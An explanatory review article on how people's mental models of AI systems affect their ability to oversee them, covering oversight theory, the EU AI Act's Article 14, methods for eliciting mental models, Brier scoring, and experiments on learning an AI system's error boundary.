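# Measuring How People's Mental Models of AI Systems Affect Their Oversight of Those Systems

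## What is a mental model of an AI system, and what does overseeing one involve?

People who use an AI system often have to catch its mistakes. Someone writing a cover letter with an AI writing assistant, for example, can accept, edit or ignore the next sentence it suggests. Suggestions occasionally contain a grammatical error, and if the writer accepts a suggestion without noticing the error, it reaches the employer. In an experiment reported in *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write cover letters with an assistant and added spelling and grammar mistakes to its suggestions.

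Designers and lawmakers commonly assume that people catch more of an AI system's mistakes when they understand the system. Research on older technology gives this assumption some support. Rismani and colleagues cite work on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understood its operating logic were better at overriding unsafe behavior than drivers who knew only how to work the controls. But a writing assistant's failures can be subtle and seldom do severe harm at once, and its developers often try to make accepting a suggestion effortless. Experiments with AI systems have given conflicting results, and interpreting them requires care about what "understanding" and "oversight" mean.

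### Mental models

A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, used to predict what the system will do and decide how to act. The idea goes back to *The Nature of Explanation*, in which the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by imitating the world. An engineer can predict whether a bridge will carry a train before building it by translating the bridge into numbers or other symbols, reasoning from these to further symbols, and translating the result back into a prediction about the real bridge. Craik compared this to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations to reproduce the height of the tide. A creature with such a "small-scale model" in its head can try out actions there before risking them in the world. Craik added that any working model must break down somewhere,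 because it differs from the thing it imitates.

According to *What are mental models?*, an introduction to the theory, cognitive scientists continued to assume that people reason by the laws of formal logic until Philip Johnson-Laird published *Mental Models* in 1983. He argued that perception produces mental models of the world, and that people reason by working with those models.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman applied the term to the devices people use. Norman, in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, starts from a target system, *t*, such as a calculator. Designers and teachers devise a conceptual model of it, *C(t)*, which is meant to be accurate and complete. The user has a mental model, *M(t)*, which usually is neither. A researcher who studies the user has only a conceptualization of that mental model, *C(M(t))*, and has to build it from observation and experiment. (How researchers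 do so for AI systems is a subject of its own.)

Norman watched experienced users solve arithmetic problems on several kinds of calculator while they thought aloud. They pressed the clear button repeatedly before each new problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. The habit, which some called a superstition, was sensible because a single rule that worked on every calculator saved them from remembering how each machine differed. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people forget the details of devices they have not used for a while, and that they confuse similar devices. A mental model need not be technically accurate, but it has to work for its owner. Catching errors requires more than that, because a model can work well for daily use and contain nothing about when the system fails.

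Researchers who study AI systems distinguish between functional and structural mental models. A functional model covers what a system does and how to use it, while a structural model also covers how the system works inside. Rismani and colleagues take this distinction from a study of music recommendation by Kulesza and colleagues. A person with a functional model of a writing assistant knows how to request a suggestion and how to steer it with an instruction. A person with a structural model also knows something about how a language model produces the suggestion. *Mental models*, a page of course notes from UC Irvine, gives the textbook view that functional models are good for everyday use and structural models are good for dealing with breakdowns. It adds that people find it difficult to acquire a structural model from use alone, which would mean that they have to be taught one.

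Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, drew attention to a more specific piece of knowledge, the AI system's error boundary, which separates the cases the system gets right from those it gets wrong. A person who knows the boundary knows when to accept a recommendation and when to override it. Boundaries differ in parsimony, meaning how simple they are to describe, and in stochasticity, meaning how far errors occur by chance within a given kind of case. If an assistant misspells every foreign surname, a user can learn its boundary quickly. If it garbles one suggestion in ten at random, the user has no pattern to learn and has to check every suggestion to catch the errors.

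Knowing how a system works is different from knowing its error boundary. Someone may be able to explain how a language model generates text but have no idea which of its sentences to distrust. A colleague who has used the same tool for a year may know where it tends to fail without being able to explain why.

### Oversight and its conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence its operation or effects. In practice, the person monitors and judges the system's work, and corrects or stops the system when needed. They can fail by accepting a wrong output (over-reliance) or rejecting a correct one (under-reliance).

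Under-reliance can make results worse. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, describes a hypothetical hospital in which doctors review the treatment plans of a tool called DocBot. DocBot is right in 90% of cases, and the doctors by themselves in 80%. Out of 100 plans, a doctor who approves everything lets 10 wrong ones through. Suppose a more critical doctor corrects 6 of those 10, but also replaces 9 of the 90 good plans with bad ones. The hospital ends up with 87 good plans, three fewer than if nobody had reviewed them. When a system is usually right, even a modest rate of mistaken rejections can cancel the benefit of catching its errors. Measures of oversight therefore have to count both missed errors and mistaken rejections.

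Who does the checking also matters. The writer of the cover letter is a user, who checks outputs for their own purposes and suffers most of the harm from a missed error. An appointed overseer is assigned to check the system, often to protect other people, such as patients or job applicants. One person sometimes holds both roles, and Sterz and colleagues warn that the roles can conflict. They give the example of a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the AI system that ranks them. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason not to correct it. Findings about users may not apply to appointed overseers, who may have more training and authority but may also spend their days watching a system that rarely fails.

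Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main aim of oversight, and they argue that a person can do this effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. The first is causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot, this might require a working stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications, the freedom to disregard its recommendation may be enough. The second is epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to recognize a risk and know what would avert it. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through, which people lose when they are badly short of sleep or when the job is too dull for anyone to concentrate on. Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, because an overseer who can override an admissions system could use that power to keep out applicants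 of color.

Sterz and colleagues derived these conditions from conceptual analysis, not experiments, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. A mental model can supply only a small share of what the conditions require. It contributes nothing directly to causal power, self-control or good intentions, and it covers only part of epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access to include understanding what the system is doing and what state it is in, the risks and benefits, the available means of intervening, the effects of each intervention, and which effects are most desirable. A mental model helps a person understand how the system behaves and how it would respond to an intervention, but the person has to watch the system to know its current state. Judging whether an output is right often takes expertise in the task, and choosing the best outcome may take knowledge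 of social norms.

To recognize an ungrammatical sentence in the cover letter, for example, the writer needs to know English well, and knowledge of language models can't replace that. The writer's mental model can still affect whether they read the suggestion closely enough to notice the error.

### What the EU AI Act asks overseers to understand

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes certain systems for hiring, law enforcement and health care. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must reach the organization that deploys it in a form that enables the assigned overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Three concern understanding:

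- Overseers must be able to properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance.
- They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.
- They must be able to interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available.

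The other two concern action. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system, and they must be able to stop it safely.

The phrase "capacities and limitations" comes close to describing a functional model with an error boundary. The article does not mention a structural model, and Sterz and colleagues likewise read it as requiring overseers to understand the system's limitations but not necessarily all its details. They also find the requirement vague and ask why the list singles out automation bias when fatigue, motivation and many other biases matter too. The vagueness has practical consequences for testing. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether human oversight is effective, including whether overseers properly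 understand a system's limits.

Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026 an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set the start date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use (listed in Annex III of the Act) and 2 August 2028 for those covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally must comply only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. The legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national enforcement authorities were late. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline lists one standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development.

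The same amending law sets a much looser requirement for ordinary users than Article 14 sets for appointed overseers. It requires companies to take measures to support AI literacy among staff who work with AI systems.

### The ironies of automation

Long before the AI Act, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the people left to supervise a machine might be badly placed to do it. The paper is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they do not know how to automate, usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

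When an operator has to take over, something unusual has probably happened, so the operator needs more skill than average. But automation has removed the daily practice that maintains skill. Manual control becomes clumsy without use, and knowledge of the process fades because people easily retrieve only what they use often. The operator also lacks a current sense of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one, but an operator who must step in suddenly doesn't have time to do this.

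Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments that found that even highly motivated people can keep watching a source of information for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called monitoring "an impossible task" when a company has installed a computer because human judgment was not good enough for the decisions, since it is unclear on what basis a human should then decide which of them to accept.

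The argument applies to mental models in particular, because Bainbridge held that working knowledge of a process develops only when people use it and get feedback on whether it worked. People taught it in a classroom without practical exercises will probably understand and remember little of it. Bainbridge suspected that plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The most successful automated systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training, because they rarely need intervention and so give operators little practice. Bainbridge's five-page paper drew on other people's studies of industrial control, and a person who approves an AI system's drafts all day is much more active than an operator who rarely intervenes. But the prediction about classroom teaching applies directly to any attempt to improve oversight by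 explaining a system to people once, before they begin.

### From explanation to oversight

Such attempts depend on a chain of cause and effect. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) sets out this chain for behavior descriptions, a type of explanation that briefly states how an AI system performs on a particular kind of case. Developers learn through testing where their system does well or badly, and they share this with users as behavior descriptions, which improve the users' mental models. Because people use their mental models to decide when to rely on an AI system, they should then more often accept its right outputs and override its wrong ones. Rismani and colleagues reasoned in much the same way about a lesson on how a system works when they predicted that people with structural models would accept fewer of the faulty suggestions.

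An explanation can fail to improve oversight at either of two steps. People may read it without changing their beliefs about the system. Or their mental model may improve without affecting what they catch, because they are short of time, lack expertise in the task or have no means of intervening. A changed mental model can even make oversight worse. Rismani and colleagues point to earlier research in which persuasive explanations left people with mental models that encouraged over-reliance. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to measure what people came to believe about the system, as well as which explanation they received and how many errors they caught.

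## How can researchers find out what someone believes about an AI system?

Researchers have to infer a person's mental model from what that person says, draws, answers or does. Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, call the question of how to survey users' mental models validly a key one for human-centered AI research, and there is still no standard answer. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a conference workshop, sort the existing methods into four families:

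- conversations led by the researcher, such as interviews and open survey questions
- accounts led by the participant, such as thinking aloud or teaching the system to someone else
- structured judgments, such as comprehension scales and prediction tests
- artifacts that the participant makes, such as drawings and sorted cards

They warn that each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results difficult to compare.

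### Interviews, think-aloud and teach-back

In an interview, the researcher might ask a user of the writing assistant how it comes up with its suggestions. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), a guide to measuring whether explanations of AI systems work, suggests asking such questions just after the person finishes a task. One sample question is about the system's main components. Another has the person imagine situations where the system might give wrong answers or lead to bad decisions, which is close to asking where the error boundary is.

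Interviews depend heavily on the interviewer's skill, as Hoffman and colleagues note, and people mostly talk about what the interviewer raises. An interviewer who has never come across a particular misconception probably won't ask about it. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues give an example that would be easy to miss. Programmers use a file called .gitignore to list files that their version-control software should ignore. A user who wrongly thinks that a coding agent cannot read the listed files may inadvertently send sensitive data to an outside company.

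In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking as they use the system, as Norman's calculator users did. This gives unexpected beliefs more chance to surface. The recordings are detailed, but they take a long time to transcribe and analyze. They also miss moments that matter most for studying oversight. A writer who accepts an assistant's faulty suggestion without questioning it says nothing about it, so the transcript doesn't show what they believed about the assistant at that moment.

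In a teach-back, participants explain the system in their own words, as if to someone who has never used it. Researchers can score the result against an expert's explanation. Hoffman and colleagues, for example, break a short explanation of a car's cruise control into ten concepts (such as the car's speed), seven relations between concepts, and six propositions (such as that the control unit calculates the car's speed). The share of these that appear in a participant's explanation indicates how complete their mental model is. This score reveals little about false beliefs unless the researchers count those as well, and it favors people who write a lot.

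Teach-back also complicates experiments, because explaining something helps people learn it. Hoffman and colleagues cite a series of studies in which self-explanation improved understanding. If an experimenter asks for a teach-back before participants check the AI system's work, it trains all of them, including the control group. Asking afterwards avoids this, but by then the participants have also learned from the task. Hoffman and colleagues consider it enough for a representative group of 10 to 12 participants to do an elicitation task. The others then get no extra training, but the researcher doesn't know what any of them believed.

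### Drawing and card sorting

A participant can also draw the system as a diagram of parts and connections. They might draw the writing assistant as a box that receives the half-finished letter, looks something up in a store of old cover letters and sends back a sentence. This would reveal a mistaken belief, since a language model does not normally retrieve its sentences from a store of letters. Hoffman and colleagues consider diagrams rich and thorough, but slow. Diagrams are better suited to beliefs about how a system works inside than to beliefs about when it fails, which are difficult to draw. In a study by St-Cyr and Burns, cited by Hoffman and colleagues, people who drew better diagrams did not do better on a prediction task.

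In card sorting, the researcher writes terms on cards and asks the participant to group those that belong together. This is quick and gives numbers that are easy to compare, but the numbers only measure how closely the participant associates the terms. If a participant groups "training data" with "mistakes", the researcher can't tell whether the participant thinks more data causes mistakes or prevents them.

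### Comprehension quizzes

A comprehension quiz consists of factual questions with known answers, such as whether a writing assistant checks its suggestions against a dictionary. Researchers can give a quiz to hundreds of people online and score it automatically. It works well as a manipulation check after a lesson, but participants may repeat the words of the lesson without being able to apply them. A quiz about how the system works also doesn't test whether participants know the system's error boundary.

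Some variants require more than recall. Hoffman and colleagues describe a glitch detector task, in which participants look for mistakes that researchers have deliberately put into an explanation of the system. In a related task, ShadowBox Lite, participants list what is good and bad about a proposed explanation, then compare their list with an expert's. The comparison can give participants new insights, so researchers who only want to measure existing beliefs should collect participants' lists before showing them the expert's.

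### Self-rated understanding and the illusion of explanatory depth

The easiest method is to ask people how well they understand the system, usually on a numerical scale. Hoffman and colleagues developed one such questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, with items on whether an explanation is satisfying, seems complete and helps the user judge when to trust the system. When eight volunteers used it to rate explanations of everyday technology, the good ones averaged 42.75 points and the deliberately bad ones 30.00, a difference that was only marginally significant. Scores may well reflect the quality of an explanation, but the scale is defined as a measure of how far people *feel* that they understand, and people can feel this even when their mental model is wrong.

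Psychologists have found that people regularly overestimate how well they understand complex things, an error they call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts the experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
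3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, of movie plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found the same overestimation in children and in experts.

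One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. The same confusion could affect surveys about AI systems. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has a good functional model of it, and may rate their understanding highly when the researcher meant to ask about its inner workings.

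*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations from an AI system give people an illusion of understanding it. The participants, who were not technical experts, played private lenders on a fictional loan platform. They saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk that the borrower would miss a payment and shading that showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the prediction. The predictions came from a model that combined the votes of 100 decision trees, too many for a person to follow. The researchers ran the study with 40 people in supervised sessions and then with 107 crowd workers online. Participants' sense of understanding fell once the researchers examined it. Explanations of single predictions had apparently left them feeling that they understood the whole model. The researchers had expected this, partly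 because facts about a borrower can interact, so one fact may matter a great deal for some borrowers and hardly at all for others.

Asking for the rating after an explanation exercise may not be enough. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. The drop in ratings may therefore partly reflect a general loss of confidence, and not only the discovery of particular gaps. If so, the second rating is more modest than the first but not necessarily better at separating people who understand the system from people who don't.

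AI systems could make the problem worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay on how scientists fool themselves, suggests that people may feel they "know" whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. A user whose assistant will answer any question about itself might mistake those answers for their own knowledge.

Self-ratings are weak evidence that an explanation has improved anyone's mental model, but they are still worth collecting as a measure of confidence. A writer who feels sure they understand the assistant may check its suggestions less carefully, whether or not the feeling is justified.

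### Prediction tests

In a prediction test, the participant sees new cases and says what the AI system will do with them. People use their mental models to make such predictions, and the researcher can check the answers by running the system. Hoffman and colleagues describe the method as a quick way to learn about someone's mental model. They recommend asking for a confidence rating and a short justification with each prediction, because people can be right for the wrong reasons. Different forms of prediction test measure different things.

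Researchers can ask participants to predict the system's output, such as whether the loan model will rate a particular applicant as high risk. But people can often do this without knowing anything about the system. If an image classifier is nearly always right, a person who sees a photo of a cat can predict the label "cat" just by recognizing the cat. The informative cases are those where the system's answer differs from the one the person would give. Nobody can predict the exact words of a system that writes text, so researchers have to ask about some feature of the output, such as whether it will contain an invented reference.

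Researchers can instead ask participants to predict whether the system will be **right**, which comes closest to measuring knowledge of the error boundary. What the test measures depends heavily on whether participants see the output first. If a writer sees the suggested sentence, they can look for mistakes in it, so the test partly measures their English. That ability is also useful in oversight, but the test isolates the writer's mental model only if they see just the letter so far and the instruction to the assistant, because they then have to rely on what they know about the assistant.

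Researchers can also ask participants to predict how the output will change when the input changes. For example, would the loan model still predict a high risk if the applicant had a clean credit history? Such questions show which inputs a person thinks matter, and in which direction. They can expose a wrong idea that fits the original cases, such as the belief that the model relies on income when it relies on a credit record that tends to accompany income. However, they don't test whether the person knows which of the model's predictions are wrong.

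Researchers can also infer predictions from choices. In *Measuring User’s Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues had people answer questions about information in a foreign language. For each question, participants either accepted a machine translation or requested a professional one. The researchers varied the quality of the translations to examine how well people anticipated where the system was likely to be wrong, and found that people improved with practice. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) similarly argues that how people play games is evidence of their mental models, in addition to what they consciously report. Choices are closer to real use, but they also depend on factors other than beliefs, such as the price and speed of each option. If a professional translation is free and instant, a sensible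 person will request one even when they think the machine translation is probably right.

The results of all these tests depend on which cases the researcher picks, and Hoffman and colleagues ask for a clear rationale for the choice. A random sample reflects normal use but may contain very few errors. A sample with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs gives more information about errors but makes the system look much worse than it is. If a system gives different answers to the same input, the researcher also has to run each case several times to learn how often the system gets it right.

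### Scoring predictions

Counting correct predictions is a poor way to score a prediction test when the AI system is usually right. If a system is right on 45 of 50 cases, a participant who has never heard of it can score 90% by predicting "right" every time.

A better method is to ask participants for the probability *p* that the system will be right in each case, and then calculate a Brier score. The outcome *o* is 1 if the system is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all cases, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

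A participant who says "90% likely to be right" for every case gets a penalty of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on each of the 45 right outputs and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 on each of the five wrong ones. The penalties total 0.45 + 4.05 = 4.5, and dividing by the 50 cases gives a score of 0.09.

Another participant says 100% for 40 cases, and the system gets all of them right. They say 50% for the other ten, and the system gets five right. They lose nothing on the 40 cases and 0.25 on each of the ten. The total is 2.5, which divided by 50 cases gives a score of 0.05.

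| What the participant says | Correct predictions | Brier score | Outputs to check to catch all five errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for every case | 45 of 50 | 0.10 | 50 |
| 90% for every case | 45 of 50 | 0.09 | 50 |
| 100% for 40 cases, 50% for ten | 45 of 50 (on average) | 0.05 | 10 |

If researchers count correct predictions, all three participants get the same score. The participant who is unsure about ten cases has to guess on them and gets five right on average. But this participant has far more useful knowledge for oversight, because checking only those ten outputs would catch every error. The other two have no reason to check one output before another.

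Measuring only calibration, which is whether stated probabilities match actual frequencies, would also fail to separate the last two participants. The system is right 90% of the time when one participant says 90%, and it is right 100% and 50% of the time when the other says 100% and 50%. They differ in how well they tell apart the cases where the system is more accurate and less accurate. A well-calibrated person who knows only the system's average accuracy scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The participant with two levels of confidence lowers this score by the average squared difference between the system's accuracy in each group of cases and its overall accuracy. That is 0.8 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.04, which is the whole difference between 0.09 and 0.05.

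Brier scores from different systems are not directly comparable. If a system is right on 49 of 50 cases, someone who always says 98% scores about 0.02 without knowing where it fails. Researchers learn more by reporting how far a participant improves on the score from always stating the system's average accuracy. For a system that is right 90% of the time, always saying 90% scores 0.09, so a participant who scores 0.05 improves on it by about 44%. The mix of cases also affects the score. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, someone who always says 90% would score 0.41, even though their belief about the system in normal use is correct.

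The scores are also unstable when there are few errors. If one of the five errors had been among the 40 cases the participant was certain about, their score would have risen from 0.05 to 0.07.

### Inferring beliefs about ability with item response theory

A researcher may want to know what someone believes about a system's abilities in general, and not just how well they predict particular cases. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, adapted a method from educational testing for this purpose. Item response theory explains a student's test score by two quantities that nobody can observe directly, the student's ability and the difficulty of the questions. In the notation of Kelly and colleagues, the number of correct answers is

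*x* = *f*(*a* − *d*)

where *a* is ability, *d* is difficulty, and *f* converts the difference into a score, with some random variation. To take a simple version, suppose that *f* turns the difference into a chance of success using the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)). When ability equals difficulty, the chance of answering a question correctly is 50%, so the expected score on 12 questions is 6. When ability exceeds difficulty by 1, the chance is 73% and the expected score is about 9. Given many scores from many people on many sets of questions, a statistician can work backwards to estimate *a* and *d*.

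Kelly and colleagues put people's *estimates* of scores into the same formula. When *x* is the score a participant thinks the AI system got, *a* is the ability they believe it has, and *d* is how hard they believe the questions are for it. A low estimate can reflect a poor opinion of the system or a belief that the questions were hard, and the formula separates the two.

In January 2023, 203 crowd workers each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers had chosen language models that were about as accurate on each topic as the human partners. Two thirds of the participants learned the true scores after each set, and the rest never did.

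Without this feedback, people on average expected the AI system to score 3.0 points more than themselves, and a human partner 0.8 points more. The researchers then compared versions of the formula to learn how people's beliefs were organized. A version that gave the AI system a separate perceived ability for each topic predicted people's later estimates slightly better than a version with a single general ability. On average, it assigned a probability of about 18% to the estimate a person actually made, compared with 16% for the simpler version and 8% for random guessing. People therefore had some idea of the AI system's strengths and weaknesses. But they expected its abilities in different topics to be much more strongly correlated than a human partner's, although the real patterns were similar.

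The researchers also tested whether people judge a partner's ability relative to their own. For human partners, the best version treated the partner's perceived ability as the participant's own plus or minus some difference. For AI systems, a version that left out the participant's view of themselves did best, but only by a small margin.

This method recovers the shape of a person's beliefs, which a single accuracy score cannot do. Its use for research on oversight is limited because participants estimated how many answers the system would get right, not which ones. Someone who correctly expects 9 out of 12 may be wrong about which three the system will miss. The study also used a single task and people without special expertise, and its findings about what people expect from AI date from early 2023.

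### Choosing and combining methods

Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. They found that the type of system and the habits of each research community shaped the choice of method more than any theory of what a mental model is, especially in research on predictive and explainable AI and on self-driving or driver-assistance vehicles. Some studies aimed to evaluate what people understood about one particular system, while others explored popular theories about a whole class of systems, such as voice assistants or chatbots. A study of popular theories may reveal much about what people think AI is, but it has no set of correct answers for scoring their knowledge of a specific tool.

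The review also found that some studies elicited analogies or human-like descriptions, which the distinction between functional and structural models does not cover. A person might think of the writing assistant as a kind of autocomplete, or as an eager intern who would rather make something up than admit ignorance. Neither accurately describes how the assistant works, but either could influence which suggestions the person checks. The intern analogy would count as a mistake on a quiz about mechanisms, but a prediction test might show that it helps the person predict the assistant's behavior quite well. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy offer nine practical guidelines intended to help researchers choose methods more deliberately and to make studies more transparent and easier to compare.

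The choice of method matters because different methods can give different answers. In *Mental Model Assessments*, Evans, Jentsch and Hitt (2001) compared three methods using 36 participants and 20 terms related to driving. Each participant rated how closely pairs of terms were related, drew a concept map and sorted cards. The results of the three methods barely agreed. On average, two people using the same method produced more similar results than one person using different methods. The order of the tasks also affected the results. These findings contradict Hoffman and colleagues, who cite the study as evidence that methods can converge.

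Older research on other kinds of systems and on teams suggests that some measures are informative. *Measuring mental models* (Rowe and Cooke, 1995) compared four measures of people's knowledge of a technical system with their performance. Three of them predicted performance, and two of those each improved the prediction beyond what the other provided. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) combined 23 studies of the mental models that members of a team share. Only methods that captured how people's knowledge was organized predicted how the teams worked together. A study that finds no link between mental models and performance may therefore have used the wrong measure.

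Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method. For research on oversight, a sensible combination would be a prediction test with probabilities, which shows how well people know the error boundary, and a few open questions about why they predict what they do.

They also propose that if a first study finds that good mental models go with good performance, later studies could measure performance alone. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* describes Bansal and colleagues as having already used performance to indicate how accurate people's mental models were. Measuring performance alone cannot show whether understanding improves oversight, because it treats good performance as proof of understanding, though it may be reasonable for other purposes. People can also perform well with a poor understanding. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study by Berry and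 Broadbent in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well, although their understanding of it was limited or even wrong.

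## How well do people predict where an AI system will fail?

People can learn to predict where an AI system will fail if its errors follow a simple rule and they find out about each error soon after it happens. They do much worse when the errors have no clear pattern, when a new version fails in new places, or when they have to guess what else the system can do from one or two answers.

### Simple and random error boundaries

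Bansal and colleagues designed a game in which crowd workers could earn money only by learning which objects an AI system got wrong (its error boundary). The workers decided whether each object on a simulated assembly line was defective, with advice from the system, called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's answer or click a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. The researchers set the true answers at random, so workers could not learn to recognize defective objects themselves. But they could learn when Marvin was wrong by using feedback after each round and visible features such as shape, color and size.

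Suppose Marvin is right 80% of the time. A worker who accepts everything gains an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object and loses 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 cents, so they earn nothing overall. A worker who always clicks "compute" also earns nothing. A worker who knows exactly which objects Marvin gets wrong earns an average of 3.2 cents per object.

On average, workers moved closer to the best possible play as the game went on. In one game, Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else. One worker lost money on a small red circle and started overriding Marvin on those. The worker then lost money on small blue circles, learned to override those too, and later made another mistake on a red one. Most of the mistakes came before round 45. Eventually the worker realized that color was irrelevant and played perfectly from then on.

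Workers earned more when the boundary was simple. They did better when Marvin failed on one combination of two features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. Earnings generally fell as the number of visible features rose, since workers had more possible rules to consider.

The researchers made Marvin's errors more random by varying how often it failed on objects that fit the rule and on objects that didn't. When Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fit the rule, and never on the others, workers were slower to trust it where it was reliable, but the share who made the best choice still rose to 100% over the game. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fit the rule and 15% of the others, that share stayed close to 50%.

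The payoffs may explain part of that last result. On objects outside the rule, accepting Marvin's answer was still the best choice, but it earned only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when Marvin never failed there. A worker who had noticed the pattern might still have clicked "compute" to avoid the occasional loss of 16 cents, and in the data would look like a worker who hadn't noticed it.

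Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version of the game and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter, to remove people who weren't really trying. This probably also removed some who tried and failed, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

### Updates that break what people have learned

Developers regularly replace a system with a more accurate one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts which patients will return to the hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and continues to trust the system on those patients.

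The researchers tested such updates in the assembly-line game. Workers judged 150 objects, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had failed on all blue squares, for example, it now failed only on small blue squares. These workers earned more than they would have without the update. For another group, the update also introduced errors on some objects that Marvin had previously judged correctly. These workers earned less than they would have without the update, because they had to learn a new boundary.

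To find out whether real updates cause this problem, the researchers defined a compatibility score:

*C* = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

A compatibility score of 1 means the new version makes no new errors. The researchers trained two kinds of model to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data improved the predictions in all six comparisons, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Even in the best case, the new version failed on about a quarter of the cases that the old one had got right. Real updates may change a model less than a 25-fold increase in data does. Penalizing new errors during training raised the scores, and the first gains came with little loss of accuracy.

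### Generalizing from one answer to other questions

A worker in Marvin's factory saw many similar objects, but a chatbot user may ask about tax law and then a recipe, and has to generalize from a few answers. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* compares this to how we judge friends. We might expect a friend who is fussy about other people's grammar to be good at constructing sentences too, even if we have never asked them about it.

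Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, define the human generalization function, *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), as a person's belief that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to another question, *x*′. To measure it, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them the model's answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, covering subjects from law and mathematics to logic puzzles.

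For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and showed those more often. BERT predicted the changes well enough to show that people generalize in consistent ways. Its predictions also suggested that people learn more from failures, since the predicted chance that someone would revise their estimate averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

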